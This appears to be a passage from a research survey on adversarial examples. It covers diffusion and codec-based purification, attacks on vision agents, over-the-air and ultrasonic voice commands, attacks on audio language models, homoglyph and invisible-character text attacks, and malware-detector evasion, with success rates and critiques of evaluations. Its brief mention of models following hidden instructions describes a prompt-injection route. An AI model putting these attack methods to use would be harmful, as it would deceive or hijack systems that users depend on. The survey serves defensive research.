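The approximation method from 2018 would have missed most of this. When Du and colleagues used it on the same kind of diffusion purifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 86.1%. With Hyperprior, however, approximate gradients succeeded where exact ones failed. A sound evaluation therefore has to try both and count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

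An evaluator can also easily exaggerate an attack on a random purifier by purifying a picture repeatedly and counting the first error as a success. The earlier DiffAttack paper reported that its attack left the purifier with 46.9% accuracy. Du and colleagues re-ran the attack, purified each altered picture 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs, and measured 61.6%.

New purifiers with higher reported accuracy continue to appear. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes one without unpredictable randomness that keeps 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels, compared with a previous best of 39.2%. The simulated attacker knew the whole system but used approximate gradients, so this figure should be compared with DiffPure's 70.6% rather than the 42.8% measured with exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) is easier to test because its purifier has 38 steps, few enough for an evaluator to compute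 full gradients.

Räber and colleagues found partial robustness in a kind of purifier that needs less computation. Some learned compression models restore a picture by generating plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what they discarded. With one of these models, CRDR, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 62.0%. At a budget of 4 levels, accuracy fell to 36.1% under a 10-step attack, 23.3% under 50 steps, and 19.2% under 400 steps.

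The same model with less realistic output kept only 7.7% accuracy after 400 steps, which supports the paper's claim that realism makes errors harder to produce. Accuracy had almost stopped falling between 200 and 400 steps, so some of the robustness at this budget is probably real. However, CRDR adds little to stronger methods, and placing it in front of 11 classifiers already trained to resist attacks lowered the accuracy of every one.

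CRDR's main advantage is speed. It processed 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds, while one diffusion purifier needed more than an hour. Speed matters because the system's owner has to run the defence on every picture, including the harmless ones.

The strongest recent results for purification come from a narrower test. Lin and colleagues asked an agent, a model that acts on what it sees, to pick one of five products on a shopping page. The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 brightness levels, a change people could notice while still recognising the product. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages.

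| Preprocessing | Attacker does not know it | Attacker knows it | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% | 3.4 points |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| Diffusion purifier, stronger noise | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

Diffusion did much better against both attackers than the methods that need little compute. But Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive figures for the purifiers as upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. Their attack averaged two random runs at each step, whereas Du and colleagues' attack averaged 20. The purifier that kept 80.8% has not yet been tested against an attack that strong.

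Purification can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. These purifiers processed the page at full size in overlapping tiles. When Lin and colleagues instead used the usual method, which first shrinks the whole picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the model's accuracy on questions about text in unaltered photographs fell by 35.7 points.

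## Audio: codecs, rooms and microphones

A voice command may pass through a loudspeaker, a room, a microphone, a codec and several software steps before it reaches a speech recogniser. Each stage changes the sound, even if it was not installed as a defence. As researchers took more of these stages into account, they disagreed more about which sounds to call adversarial.

### What each stage removes

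When an attacker plays a recording near someone's phone, the signal first passes through a loudspeaker, which cannot play peaks above the largest value the file can hold. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, had to drop some of their attack recordings for this reason.

In the room, sound reaches the microphone directly and also as echoes from walls and furniture. A room impulse response, h, lists how strongly the sound arrives after each delay. If x is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, the microphone receives

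x_h(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n − 1) + h(2)·x(n − 2) + …

In a room, each sample the microphone receives is a weighted sum of the current sample and earlier ones. The room is therefore linear preprocessing, like most image resizing, and can cancel some patterns. Suppose the direct sound and one equally strong echo arrive one sample apart. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) and almost vanishes, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 2, 2, 2, 1) and gets louder. At 16,000 samples a second, a one-sample delay means the echo's path is about 2 centimetres longer, so moving the phone slightly can change which patterns cancel.

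*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes how the device captures sound. The microphone's membrane turns air pressure into an electrical signal, and an amplifier strengthens it. A low-pass filter then removes frequencies above 20,000 cycles a second (20 kilohertz, or kHz), the upper limit of human hearing. A digitiser measures the remaining signal, typically 44,100 times a second, and software discards stretches that are too quiet to identify.

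If the sound travels over a network, a codec compresses it, discarding much of what listeners would not hear, and restores the rest at the other end. Messaging apps re-encode voice notes with the Opus codec, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3 (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026, *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*).

The recogniser's own software usually resamples the sound, which removes the highest remaining frequencies, and then often computes a spectrogram, as Whisper's does. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues explain in *WaveGuard* (2021) that computing the spectrogram also discards phase, each wave's position in its cycle. Two recordings with visibly different waveforms can therefore give the model almost the same input.

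### From files to rooms

An attacker who sends a file skips the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied this easier case in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They knew every parameter of their target, Mozilla's version of the recogniser DeepSpeech. For each of 100 recordings, they chose ten wrong sentences at random and looked for a quiet perturbation that would make DeepSpeech transcribe the recording as each sentence. All 1,000 attempts produced exactly the chosen sentence.

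The perturbations averaged −31 dB, meaning their loudest sample had about 2.8% of the amplitude of the recording's loudest sample. Most lay between −15 dB (18%) and −45 dB (0.6%). An improved search lowered the average to −38 dB (1.3%), but those files were certain to work only if the recogniser used a simpler method of assembling letters into a transcript. Making classical music transcribe as a sentence required a perturbation of −20 dB. Making speech transcribe as nothing was easiest and required a perturbation of less than −45 dB.

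The basic examples in Carlini and Wagner's work were adversarial only for a system that read the file directly. Carlini and Wagner found that trivial changes, such as adding random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary speech, could make these examples "non-adversarial". Perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder to survive such noise, and about 15 dB louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude, to survive MP3 compression. None of the examples worked when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone, so Carlini and Wagner considered the practical threat limited.

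Schönherr and colleagues hold that audio adversarial examples are a real threat only if they still work when played over the air. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech-recognition toolkit, and again knew all its parameters. They designed each perturbation to work across many simulated rooms that differed in size and echo, then tested the results in a real laboratory with adjustable acoustics. They played each recording five times and counted how often Kaldi transcribed it exactly as intended. The reverberation time in the table is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB.

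| Reverberation time | Simulation covered 0.03 seconds of echoes | Simulation covered 0.5 seconds of echoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Allowing for longer echoes helped in the more reverberant rooms but required louder perturbations. The average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 7.6 to 3.2 dB, at which the perturbation has nearly half the energy of the speech. When Schönherr and colleagues restricted the changes to sounds that people would barely notice, at most 2 of 20 recordings worked. Attacks that worked in a room therefore lost much of the inaudibility that researchers had emphasised in attacks on files.

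They also tested three ordinary rooms. With a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, two recordings worked in a lecture room, one in a meeting room and one in an office. With the path blocked, only one recording worked, in the office with the loudspeaker outside the open door.

Across speech, music and birdsong, Schönherr and colleagues got six exact successes with perturbations tailored to the room and six with general ones. The general method's transcripts were closer to the intended sentence on average, and the researchers concluded that an attacker does better without tailoring. But because the two methods tied on exact successes, the experiment gives little reason to think that knowing the room is a disadvantage.

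Attacks on real products have had higher success rates. Hussain and colleagues report that an attack called Devil's Whisper, which hid commands in music and used surrogate models, succeeded with 98% of its target commands on devices including Google Home and Amazon Alexa. The attack was very sensitive to volume, distance and the brand of loudspeaker.

### How wrong a transcript has to be

A transcript can be slightly wrong, so a definition of an adversarial example has to specify how much error counts. Carlini and Wagner considered small errors useless to an attacker, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" achieves little. Hussain and colleagues instead call an altered recording adversarial if the perturbation stays within a budget and the character error rate between its transcript and the original recording's transcript exceeds a chosen threshold. This rate is the number of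 letters one must change, add or delete to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

The threshold can exclude important changes and include unimportant ones. For one kind of attack, Hussain and colleagues required a rate above 0.5. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" takes four edits in ten characters, a rate of 0.4, so it would not count, even though it would send a car the wrong way. A garbled version of an unimportant remark could easily exceed the threshold. The rate also compares two outputs of the model, so, as with other prediction-change definitions, a perturbation that corrects a mistake can count as adversarial.

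Some attacks lengthen a model's spoken reply but barely change its words. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that listen to speech and answer aloud. They tried to stop the models from ending their replies, using perturbations that changed no audio sample by more than 0.0001. On two models, 87% and 84% of the altered recordings produced replies of the maximum length the experiment allowed, while random noise never did. On average, replies grew to more than four times their usual length, mostly because the models produced long silences. In a related test, a language model compared the words of the attacked and normal replies and gave an average score of 4.75 out of 5 for preserving meaning and quality.

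These replies are nearly correct if judged only by the transcript. They count as errors only if the reference answer includes when to stop, and a company that pays for computing time has good reason to include it. This choice is easy to miss when the reference answer is called a "label", because a label has no length.

### Commands that nobody can hear

Zhang and colleagues found a way to send a phone a spoken command that makes no audible sound. It relies on a flaw in the microphone and amplifier. Ideally, each would only multiply the incoming signal by a constant. Real components also add a small amount of the signal's square:

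output = A·s + B·s².

Squaring a signal that contains two frequencies creates new ones, including their difference. In one test, Zhang and colleagues broadcast sound at 18, 20 and 22 kHz, and the microphone's output contained a 2 kHz tone. The tone forms before the signal reaches the low-pass filter, which removes the high frequencies but lets the tone through. With more elaborate ultrasound, the same effect can produce a whole spoken command inside the device.

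The researchers tested 16 devices and seven recognisers, including Siri and Alexa, and each of their attacks worked on at least one system. *Inaudible Voice Commands*, also from 2017, reports that a similar attack succeeded 100% of the time on an Android phone from 3 metres away and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo from 2 metres.

In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) say these sounds are not adversarial examples, because a person should recognise an adversarial example as something benign while the model gets it wrong, and here the person hears nothing. They also exclude hidden voice commands, which are audible but garbled, because these can make a listener suspicious. Their own attack fits this definition. Using only the model's scores, they added faint noise to one-second recordings of single words and made the model report a chosen wrong word in 87% of attempts.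 When 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful recordings, they still gave the original word 89% of the time.

Others draw the same line. Schönherr and colleagues state that some ultrasound attacks are not adversarial examples, and *MetaGuardian* (2025) lists adversarial, inaudible and laser attacks as three separate threats to voice assistants. (A laser attack shines a flickering beam at the microphone, which responds as if to sound.)

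The best argument for this view is that the recogniser makes no mistake. The signal that reaches it contains a voice speaking the command, and a careful person who listened to the device's internal recording would write down the same words. Retraining the recogniser to ignore them would be the wrong fix, because it would then ignore the same command from the device's owner. The fault lies in the microphone and amplifier. A separate name points engineers to that hardware, whereas the term "adversarial example" might not.

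But Alzantot and colleagues give a different, weaker reason, based on what the listener hears. An input can have a correct answer even if the listener hears nothing. The correct transcript of silence is an empty one, and Carlini and Wagner treated that as a possible output when they made speech disappear from the transcript. The model that Alzantot and colleagues attacked has a "silence" category, so if a microphone turned ultrasound into the word "yes" and the model answered "yes", that answer would be wrong by the model's own categories.

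The criterion of Alzantot and colleagues also depends on irrelevant sounds. If a radio is playing when the ultrasonic command arrives, and the assistant still executes it, the listener hears a benign song while the system detects a command. By their criterion, this mixture could be an adversarial example, but the same ultrasound would stop being one as soon as somebody switched off the radio.

If an intruder whispers a command to a voice assistant while its owner is out, and the assistant transcribes it correctly, the intruder has given an order without permission but the system has made no recognition error. Nobody else heard the whisper, but anyone present could have. An ultrasonic command is different because even a careful listener standing beside the phone would hear nothing.

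If we count errors of the whole system, an ultrasonic command is therefore adversarial for the device but not for the recogniser inside it. The same applies to the picture of a sheep with a hidden wolf. Goodfellow's definition includes both, as long as somebody intended the mistake. Neither approach specifies how much hardware belongs to "the system". If it starts at the microphone's membrane, a laser beam is also an input, and its correct transcript is empty too.

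### Making the attacker audible

If people and recognisers used exactly the same parts of a sound, an attacker could not send a recogniser anything that people couldn't hear. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tried to bring the two closer in *DOMPTEUR*. They accepted that some adversarial examples would always exist and aimed to make them audible to people.

They added two steps to Kaldi. The first kept only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 Hz, where most of the information in speech lies. The second used a model of human hearing to estimate the masking threshold for each moment and frequency, and set everything below it to zero. They could also raise this threshold by a margin, Φ, to remove sounds that people would only just hear. They retrained the recogniser on the filtered sound so that it learned to work without the removed parts.

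The attacker in their tests knew the whole system, including both filters, and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report".

| System and attack | Successful attacks out of 50 | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack not hidden | 50 | 5.8 dB |
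| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 dB | 0 | none succeeded |

A negative ratio means the perturbation has more energy than the speech, roughly 36 times as much at −15.6 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that their method forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, but this figure compares the first row of the table with the two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12. The result at Φ = 6 is more informative because it is based on 46 successful attacks. These needed about 13 dB more noise than the hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi.

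The protection makes the recogniser less accurate on unaltered speech. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of substituted, dropped and inserted words as a percentage of the words spoken. Ordinary Kaldi's rate on unaltered speech was 5.90%. Limiting the frequencies alone lowered it to 5.55%, which supports the claim that the recogniser did not need the frequencies it removed. Adding the hearing model raised it to 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14.

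At Φ = 0 every attack succeeded, even though the system had deleted everything that the hearing model classed as inaudible. The filter's design suggests why. It either deletes a component of the sound or passes it on unchanged, so if an attacker makes an audible component very slightly louder, the filter passes on the change, though a listener may not notice it. The effect was clearest in music, where hidden attacks at Φ = 0 succeeded all 50 times at a ratio of 26.4 dB, quieter than the unhidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

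Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of original and attacked recordings. The ratings differed strongly between versions, and the researchers concluded that people could easily tell attacks on the filtered system from clean recordings. However, participants could compare the attacked versions with the original, which a person at home could not do. They also rated only sound quality, and a listener may hear harsh noise without realising that it contains a command. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe making an attack's hidden words understandable to people as a goal for future work.

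Tests on 50 recordings with one target sentence cannot establish that no attack works at Φ = 14. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that other recordings might still yield a successful attack.

Hussain and colleagues used similar knowledge of speech to build a detector. It transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation such as resampling, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Against attacks designed without regard to the detector, it classified 95% to 100% of cases correctly when the attacker wanted a particular sentence transcribed, including with the attack that Qin and colleagues designed to survive room echoes. Its accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, against a single perturbation meant to garble any recording, because that attack left the transcript closer to what the speaker had said.

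When the attacker knew about the detector, simple resampling and filtering gave less protection. Hussain and colleagues report that rebuilding the sound from its spectrogram, or from a mathematical model of the vocal tract, held up better. To get past either method, the attacker had to add clearly audible noise.

### Codecs as a defence

A codec also discards detail, and many systems already contain one. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested how well codecs protect two speech recognisers, the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attacker tried to cause as many transcription errors as possible rather than produce a particular sentence.

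They first checked that the choice of perturbation mattered, not just its size. Each recording was scaled so that its loudest sample was 1, and no sample could change by more than 0.001. That limit is −60 dB by Carlini and Wagner's measure, far quieter than their perturbations, but causing any errors at all is an easier task than theirs. The table gives word error rates for 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud.

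| Recording | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| With random noise | 5.21% | 3.89% |
| With a chosen perturbation | 38.46% | 10.06% |

The comparison slightly favours the chosen perturbation, which can push every sample to the limit, while random values between −0.001 and 0.001 have on average only about 58% of that strength. This difference cannot explain the result, because noise with a budget 20 times as large raised Whisper's word error rate only to 6.14%, while a chosen perturbation with that budget raised it to 95.52%.

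Prescott and colleagues then passed the attacked recordings through five codecs before transcription. Two of them, MP3 and Opus, were conventional. The other three (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) were neural codecs, which use trained networks to compress and rebuild the sound. The attacker knew the recogniser but did not account for the codec.

| Codec | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
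| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi | 8.94% | 5.17% |

The neural codecs removed most of the damage. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than with no codec, probably because compression this severe damages the speech itself. Every codec ran at about 4,500 bits a second, except MP3, whose minimum is 8,000. This makes the comparison fair in terms of compression, but it does not show how MP3 or Opus would perform at higher rates.

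A neural codec's encoder turns sound into lists of numbers and replaces each list with the closest entry in a table called a codebook. A second codebook approximates what the first one missed, a third approximates what is still missing, and a setting for how many codebooks to use controls how much detail survives. As an example with single numbers instead of lists, suppose the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The value 7.3 becomes 5, with 2.3 left over, and the second codebook adds 2, for a total of 7. A perturbation that raises the value to 7.4 disappears, because 7.4 also becomes 7. Raising it by 0.3 to 7.6 changes the output by 1, because the first codebook now gives 10 and the second subtracts 2, for a total of 8. With only the first codebook, the output would jump from 5 to 10.

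A middle number of codebooks often worked best against the attacker who ignored the codec. With too few, the codec garbled ordinary speech, and with too many, it preserved the perturbation. An engineer who tested only against this attacker might reasonably have chosen a middle setting and considered the defense sufficient.

Prescott and colleagues next tried two adaptive attacks. The first used the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation, which computes gradients as if the codec made no change. The codecs seemed to hold up extremely well. With EnCodec and a budget of 0.005, Whisper's word error rate was only 7.10% on a subset of 500 recordings, whereas the attacker who ignored EnCodec had caused 10.53% with a fifth of that budget. A better-informed attacker doing worse is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Measurements confirmed that the attack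 was making little progress.

While searching for a perturbation, the second attack replaced the abrupt choice of the nearest codebook entry with a gradual blend of nearby entries, so that it could follow a gradient from one entry to another. The researchers then tested the perturbation on the real codec. Word error rates rose substantially at low and middle numbers of codebooks, and the advantage of the middle setting largely disappeared. In many cases adding codebooks now lowered the error rate or made little difference, although the pattern varied with the codec and the recogniser.

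The best setting had therefore depended at least as much on the first attack as on the codec. Prescott and colleagues do not claim that their stronger attack is the worst possible, since they used the same attack settings for every codec. They also limited the study to small recognisers, clear read speech and attacks that only cause errors. Making a recogniser output a sentence the attacker has chosen is harder, so a codec might protect better against that.

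Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, had avoided this problem by leaving out non-adaptive attacks, arguing that such attacks make defences look better than they are. They studied systems that identify who is speaking. Their best defence added random noise and then rebuilt the speech with a neural network, which raised average accuracy under attack from 52% to 93%. They also pointed out that an earlier study of MP3 as a defence had tested it only against the fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks.

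### What a codec carries through

A codec has to preserve the features people use to recognise voices, words and music, so an attack built from those features is likely to survive too. Roh and colleagues tested this idea on models that take a recording as input and respond in text. They changed EnCodec's internal representation, the numbers from which it rebuilds a sound, rather than the sound wave itself. The attacker had full access to the target model and to EnCodec. An attempt counted as successful only if the model's answer contained the attacker's exact chosen words.

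After Opus compression at moderate rates, these attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average across three models and several tasks. Attacks on the sound wave succeeded at most 26% of the time, but Roh and colleagues measured those on one model and one task, a voice assistant for a bank. The fairest comparison tests both kinds of attack on that task, with 50 recordings, equally strong perturbations and the same allowance for compression.

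| Codec, at 64,000 to 192,000 bits a second | Changes in EnCodec's representation | Changes in the sound wave |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80% to 88% | 22% to 26% |
| MP3 | 74% to 90% | 22% to 24% |
| AAC | 2% | 0% |

The advantage also held under MP3, which the attacker had not prepared for, so it was not specific to Opus. Roh and colleagues attributed it to the frequencies of the perturbations. The successful perturbations had 88.4% of their energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for changes to the sound wave. Random changes to EnCodec's representation also stayed mostly below 4 kHz, so this concentration came largely from EnCodec rather than from the search for an error.

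Roh and colleagues write that no earlier attack had survived codec compression, but in 2018 Carlini and Wagner published one that survived MP3 compression, though it needed a much louder perturbation. The new attack is also loud. In the comparison above, its signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, which means the perturbation had roughly a quarter of the recording's energy. An automatic measure suggested that the speech remained easy to understand, but listeners might still notice the perturbation. The altered recording is an adversarial example if the definition depends on the error it causes or its maker's intent, but probably not if the definition requires an imperceptible change.

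These results are compatible with those of Prescott and colleagues. A codec removes much of a perturbation designed without it in mind, but far less of one built from what the codec keeps. In these experiments, a perturbation designed for one of the three models did not work on the other two unless the researchers optimised it again.

AAC stopped nearly all the attacks on the bank's assistant for two of the three models, but for the third, Qwen2.5-Omni, they still succeeded 54% to 66% of the time. Roh and colleagues suggest that AAC coarsens the frequencies that EnCodec's representation depends on. For the model in the table, a recording that gives the bank's assistant a false instruction after a messaging app re-encodes it with Opus will therefore usually fail if it arrives as AAC instead.

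## Text and software: where small has another meaning

An attacker can raise one audio sample by 0.0001, but text changes by whole characters and programs by whole instructions. A small change to text or software therefore has to mean something other than a small change in a numerical value.

### Four edits to one sentence

Suppose a model classifies product reports by whether they describe the product as safe. One report reads "The heater is not safe". The table shows four edits to this sentence, including one that replaces a letter with a homoglyph, a different character that looks the same.

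| New version | Characters changed | Would a reader notice? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words, but the a in "safe" is a Cyrillic letter | 1 | No | Yes |
| "The heater is not saef" | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| "Using this appliance is dangerous" | Nearly all | Only beside the original | Roughly |
| "The heater is now safe" | 1 | Only beside the original | No |

Counting changed characters, the text version of the L0 norm, can give the same size to an invisible edit and one that reverses the meaning. Measuring the change in the stored numbers works even worse. Unicode, the standard character set, assigns 97 to the Latin a, 98 to b and 1,072 to the Cyrillic letter that looks like a. Replacing a with b therefore counts as a change of 1, while the invisible swap to the Cyrillic letter counts as a change of 975.

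*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires adversarial changes to be imperceptible but acknowledges that this is harder to ensure for text than for images. Researchers therefore usually limit the distance from the original text and also allow only certain kinds of edit, so that the meaning stays roughly the same.

Paraphrases are also a problem for two of the definitions of an error. In translation, a reworded sentence should often get a different translation. Under the prediction-change definition, that correct new translation would count as an adversarial success. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it would be compared with the translation of the original sentence, which the model never received. Only the error-region definition depends on whether the output is right for the new wording.

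### Characters, tokens and the model's input

As part of preprocessing, a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model receives these numbers rather than the characters a person reads. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that one tokeniser may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s", and that GPT-4's splits 1337 into 133 and 7.

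A tokeniser with "safe" in its vocabulary may have no entry for the version with the Cyrillic letter. It then breaks the word into less common pieces or, in some older systems, replaces it with an "unknown" marker. The two sentences look identical to people but give the model different inputs, which is the reverse of what happened with the pictures with two and three bands.

Text can produce collisions, as images can. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokeniser of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly brackets. If it replaces opening and closing brackets with the same "unknown" marker, two lines of code that differ only in those brackets become the same input, and training cannot teach the model to distinguish them.

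To measure the tokeniser's influence, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small language models with the same architecture, starting parameters and text sources but different tokenisers. They tested the models on about 5,000 questions in five languages, including versions with look-alike letters, missing accents and decorative characters. Two unusual designs held up substantially better than the standard ones. ByT5 reads single bytes and has a vocabulary of only 259, and TokenMonster looks ahead before choosing a split. All 14 models did poorly on decorative characters, such as letters inside circles. Each model was trained on its own tokeniser's output, so the comparison measures the tokeniser's effect on training as well as on the final input.

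A system can standardise text before splitting it. *Data interference* (2025) describes the four normalisation forms that Unicode defines for this. A file can store é as one character or as an e followed by an accent. NFC joins the e and the accent into one character, while NFD separates them. The other two forms also replace variants such as a circled 1 with the plain digit. None of the four merges the Latin a with its Cyrillic look-alike, because they are different letters and Russian text needs the Cyrillic one.

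Even mild normalisation can hurt model performance. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared three pairs of tokenisers that differed only in whether they applied NFC. Adding NFC slightly lowered the average score across 31 languages in all three pairs, and in two of them the drop exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

### Bad characters, then and now

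In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) measured how such changes affected the language models of the time. They tested eight models, including commercial systems from Google and Microsoft, on five tasks. Besides look-alikes, they used invisible characters and control codes that make the displayed text differ from the stored text. The simulated attacker had unlimited queries but no access to the parameters, and could make up to five changes. In one example, a single Cyrillic letter in "paypal" made Google Translate return the Russian word for "father".

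One change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. On a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the best attack used five changes to produce the attacker's chosen label in 80.0% of attempts. An attacker who saw only the model's labels, not its scores, succeeded in 79.6%.

The 80.0% includes some easy successes. The model had three possible labels and the attacker aimed for each in turn, so one attempt in three asked for the answer that the model already gave. If all of those succeeded, the rate for the remaining attempts was

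(0.80 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 70%.

For a model that labels six emotions, the same correction lowers the result from 79.2% to about 75%. A third model, which finds names in text, gave the chosen label in 90.2% of attempts, but an attempt counted as a success if even one token in the output had that label.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight models. Boucher and colleagues suspect that the tokenisers ignored the characters or that the characters had appeared in the training data. If a tokeniser discards these characters, adding them doesn't change the model's input, so the same altered sentence can be adversarial for one system and harmless for another.

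Boucher and colleagues also tested a defence that draws the text as a picture and reads it back with text-recognition software, so the model receives what a person would see. For a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

The defence was tested on attacks designed without accounting for it, which is usually weak evidence that a defence works. But if a change to the file's characters leaves the rendered image exactly the same, the text-recognition program receives the same input, so knowing about the defence does not help the attacker. This guarantee does not cover look-alike characters that differ by even a few pixels.

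Current chat models handle look-alike characters far better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to write homework questions that students could read but AI systems would answer wrongly. Swapping characters alone did not work. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered one question correctly when look-alikes had replaced nearly every character and people could hardly read it. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised such textbook problems.

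The same ability can cause errors when an edit changes the text's meaning. One textbook problem asks students to prove or disprove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational, which is true. When the researchers deleted the word "rational", the statement became false, since √2 × √2 = 2. The models put the word back and proved the original statement. This resembles the case where someone redrew the 3 as a 5 and the model still answered 3, although a human reader might also take the missing word for a typing mistake.

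Context helps a model less when the obscured detail could have been anything. Alexander and colleagues changed the problem to ask about the product of 7x and y, then replaced the 7 with a look-alike that the models did not recognise. ChatGPT proved the result for xy instead. They report that a few changes of this kind were enough for all their questions. In this example, however, ChatGPT's verdict of "true" was right for both versions, so it made an error only if the reference answer is the proof rather than the verdict.

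Hidden text can also cause trouble when a model reads it correctly. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tested five leading models, warns that a model may follow instructions written in characters that people cannot see.

Visible misspellings have also continued to cause errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors on different countries' keyboards. These consistently lowered performance, especially on writing and reasoning tasks, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Translation may be easier, since *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 coped with misspellings nearly as well as people do. Rewording can also lower performance. Alexander and colleagues cite work by Hao and others in which models did significantly worse on mathematics problems after changes that left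 the mathematics the same.

Like the accidentally exported PDF, an unintentional typo that makes the model err can be an adversarial example under the error-region definition but not under Goodfellow's.

### Changing the numbers or changing the program

Differences between displayed and stored text can also fool people. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes source code that appears to do one thing when a programmer reviews it but does another when compiled and run. The reviewer makes the mistake, so this code is not an adversarial example.

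DREBIN, a learned malware detector for Android apps, represents each app as a feature vector, a list of ones and zeros recording whether the app contains each of many components, such as a permission or a web address. It adds up a learned weight for every component present. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these vectors, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs. Changing a one to a zero in the vector is easy, but an attacker needs a working app that produces the new vector.

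Suppose a detector records an app's features as a list of 0s and 1s, adds up the weights of the features present, and flags any app that scores above zero. A malicious app scores 1.0. A photo-sharing screen has a weight of −1.5, so changing its entry from 0 to 1 lowers the score to −0.5 and removes the flag. But the screen needs an image library to work, and the library has a weight of +0.7. If the attacker adds both to the real app, it scores 0.2 and the detector still flags it. No working app matches the list that scored −0.5.

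Pierazzi and colleagues call such extra changes side-effect features and write them as η. In the notation used for images, the attacker wants t(x) + δ, but the altered program produces t(x) + δ + η. For software, the attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and η may help or hurt the attack.

They prove that a program can fool the detector only if some permitted feature vector does, because the program has to produce such a vector. They also prove that if a permitted feature vector fools the detector, some program does too, as long as the attacker knows how to change any feature by any permitted amount without changing the others. Attackers can nearly do this with pixels but rarely with software. A proof that no permitted feature vector fools a detector therefore rules out real attacks, provided the permitted set includes every vector that real programs can produce. Finding a feature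 vector that fools the detector shows only that a real attack might exist.

### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone designing an attack on real objects should specify four things:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit. An attacker might be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** what must stay the same, such as a program's function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so the definition relies on a chosen set of tests.
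- **Plausibility:** whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the attack survives steps such as image compression, noise filtering or the removal of unused code.

The formal version of the last condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because it requires preprocessing to leave the altered object unchanged. JPEG compression changes almost every picture slightly, so the condition would exclude even a picture that still fools the model after compression. The attacker only needs the whole system, f∘t, to still make the error.

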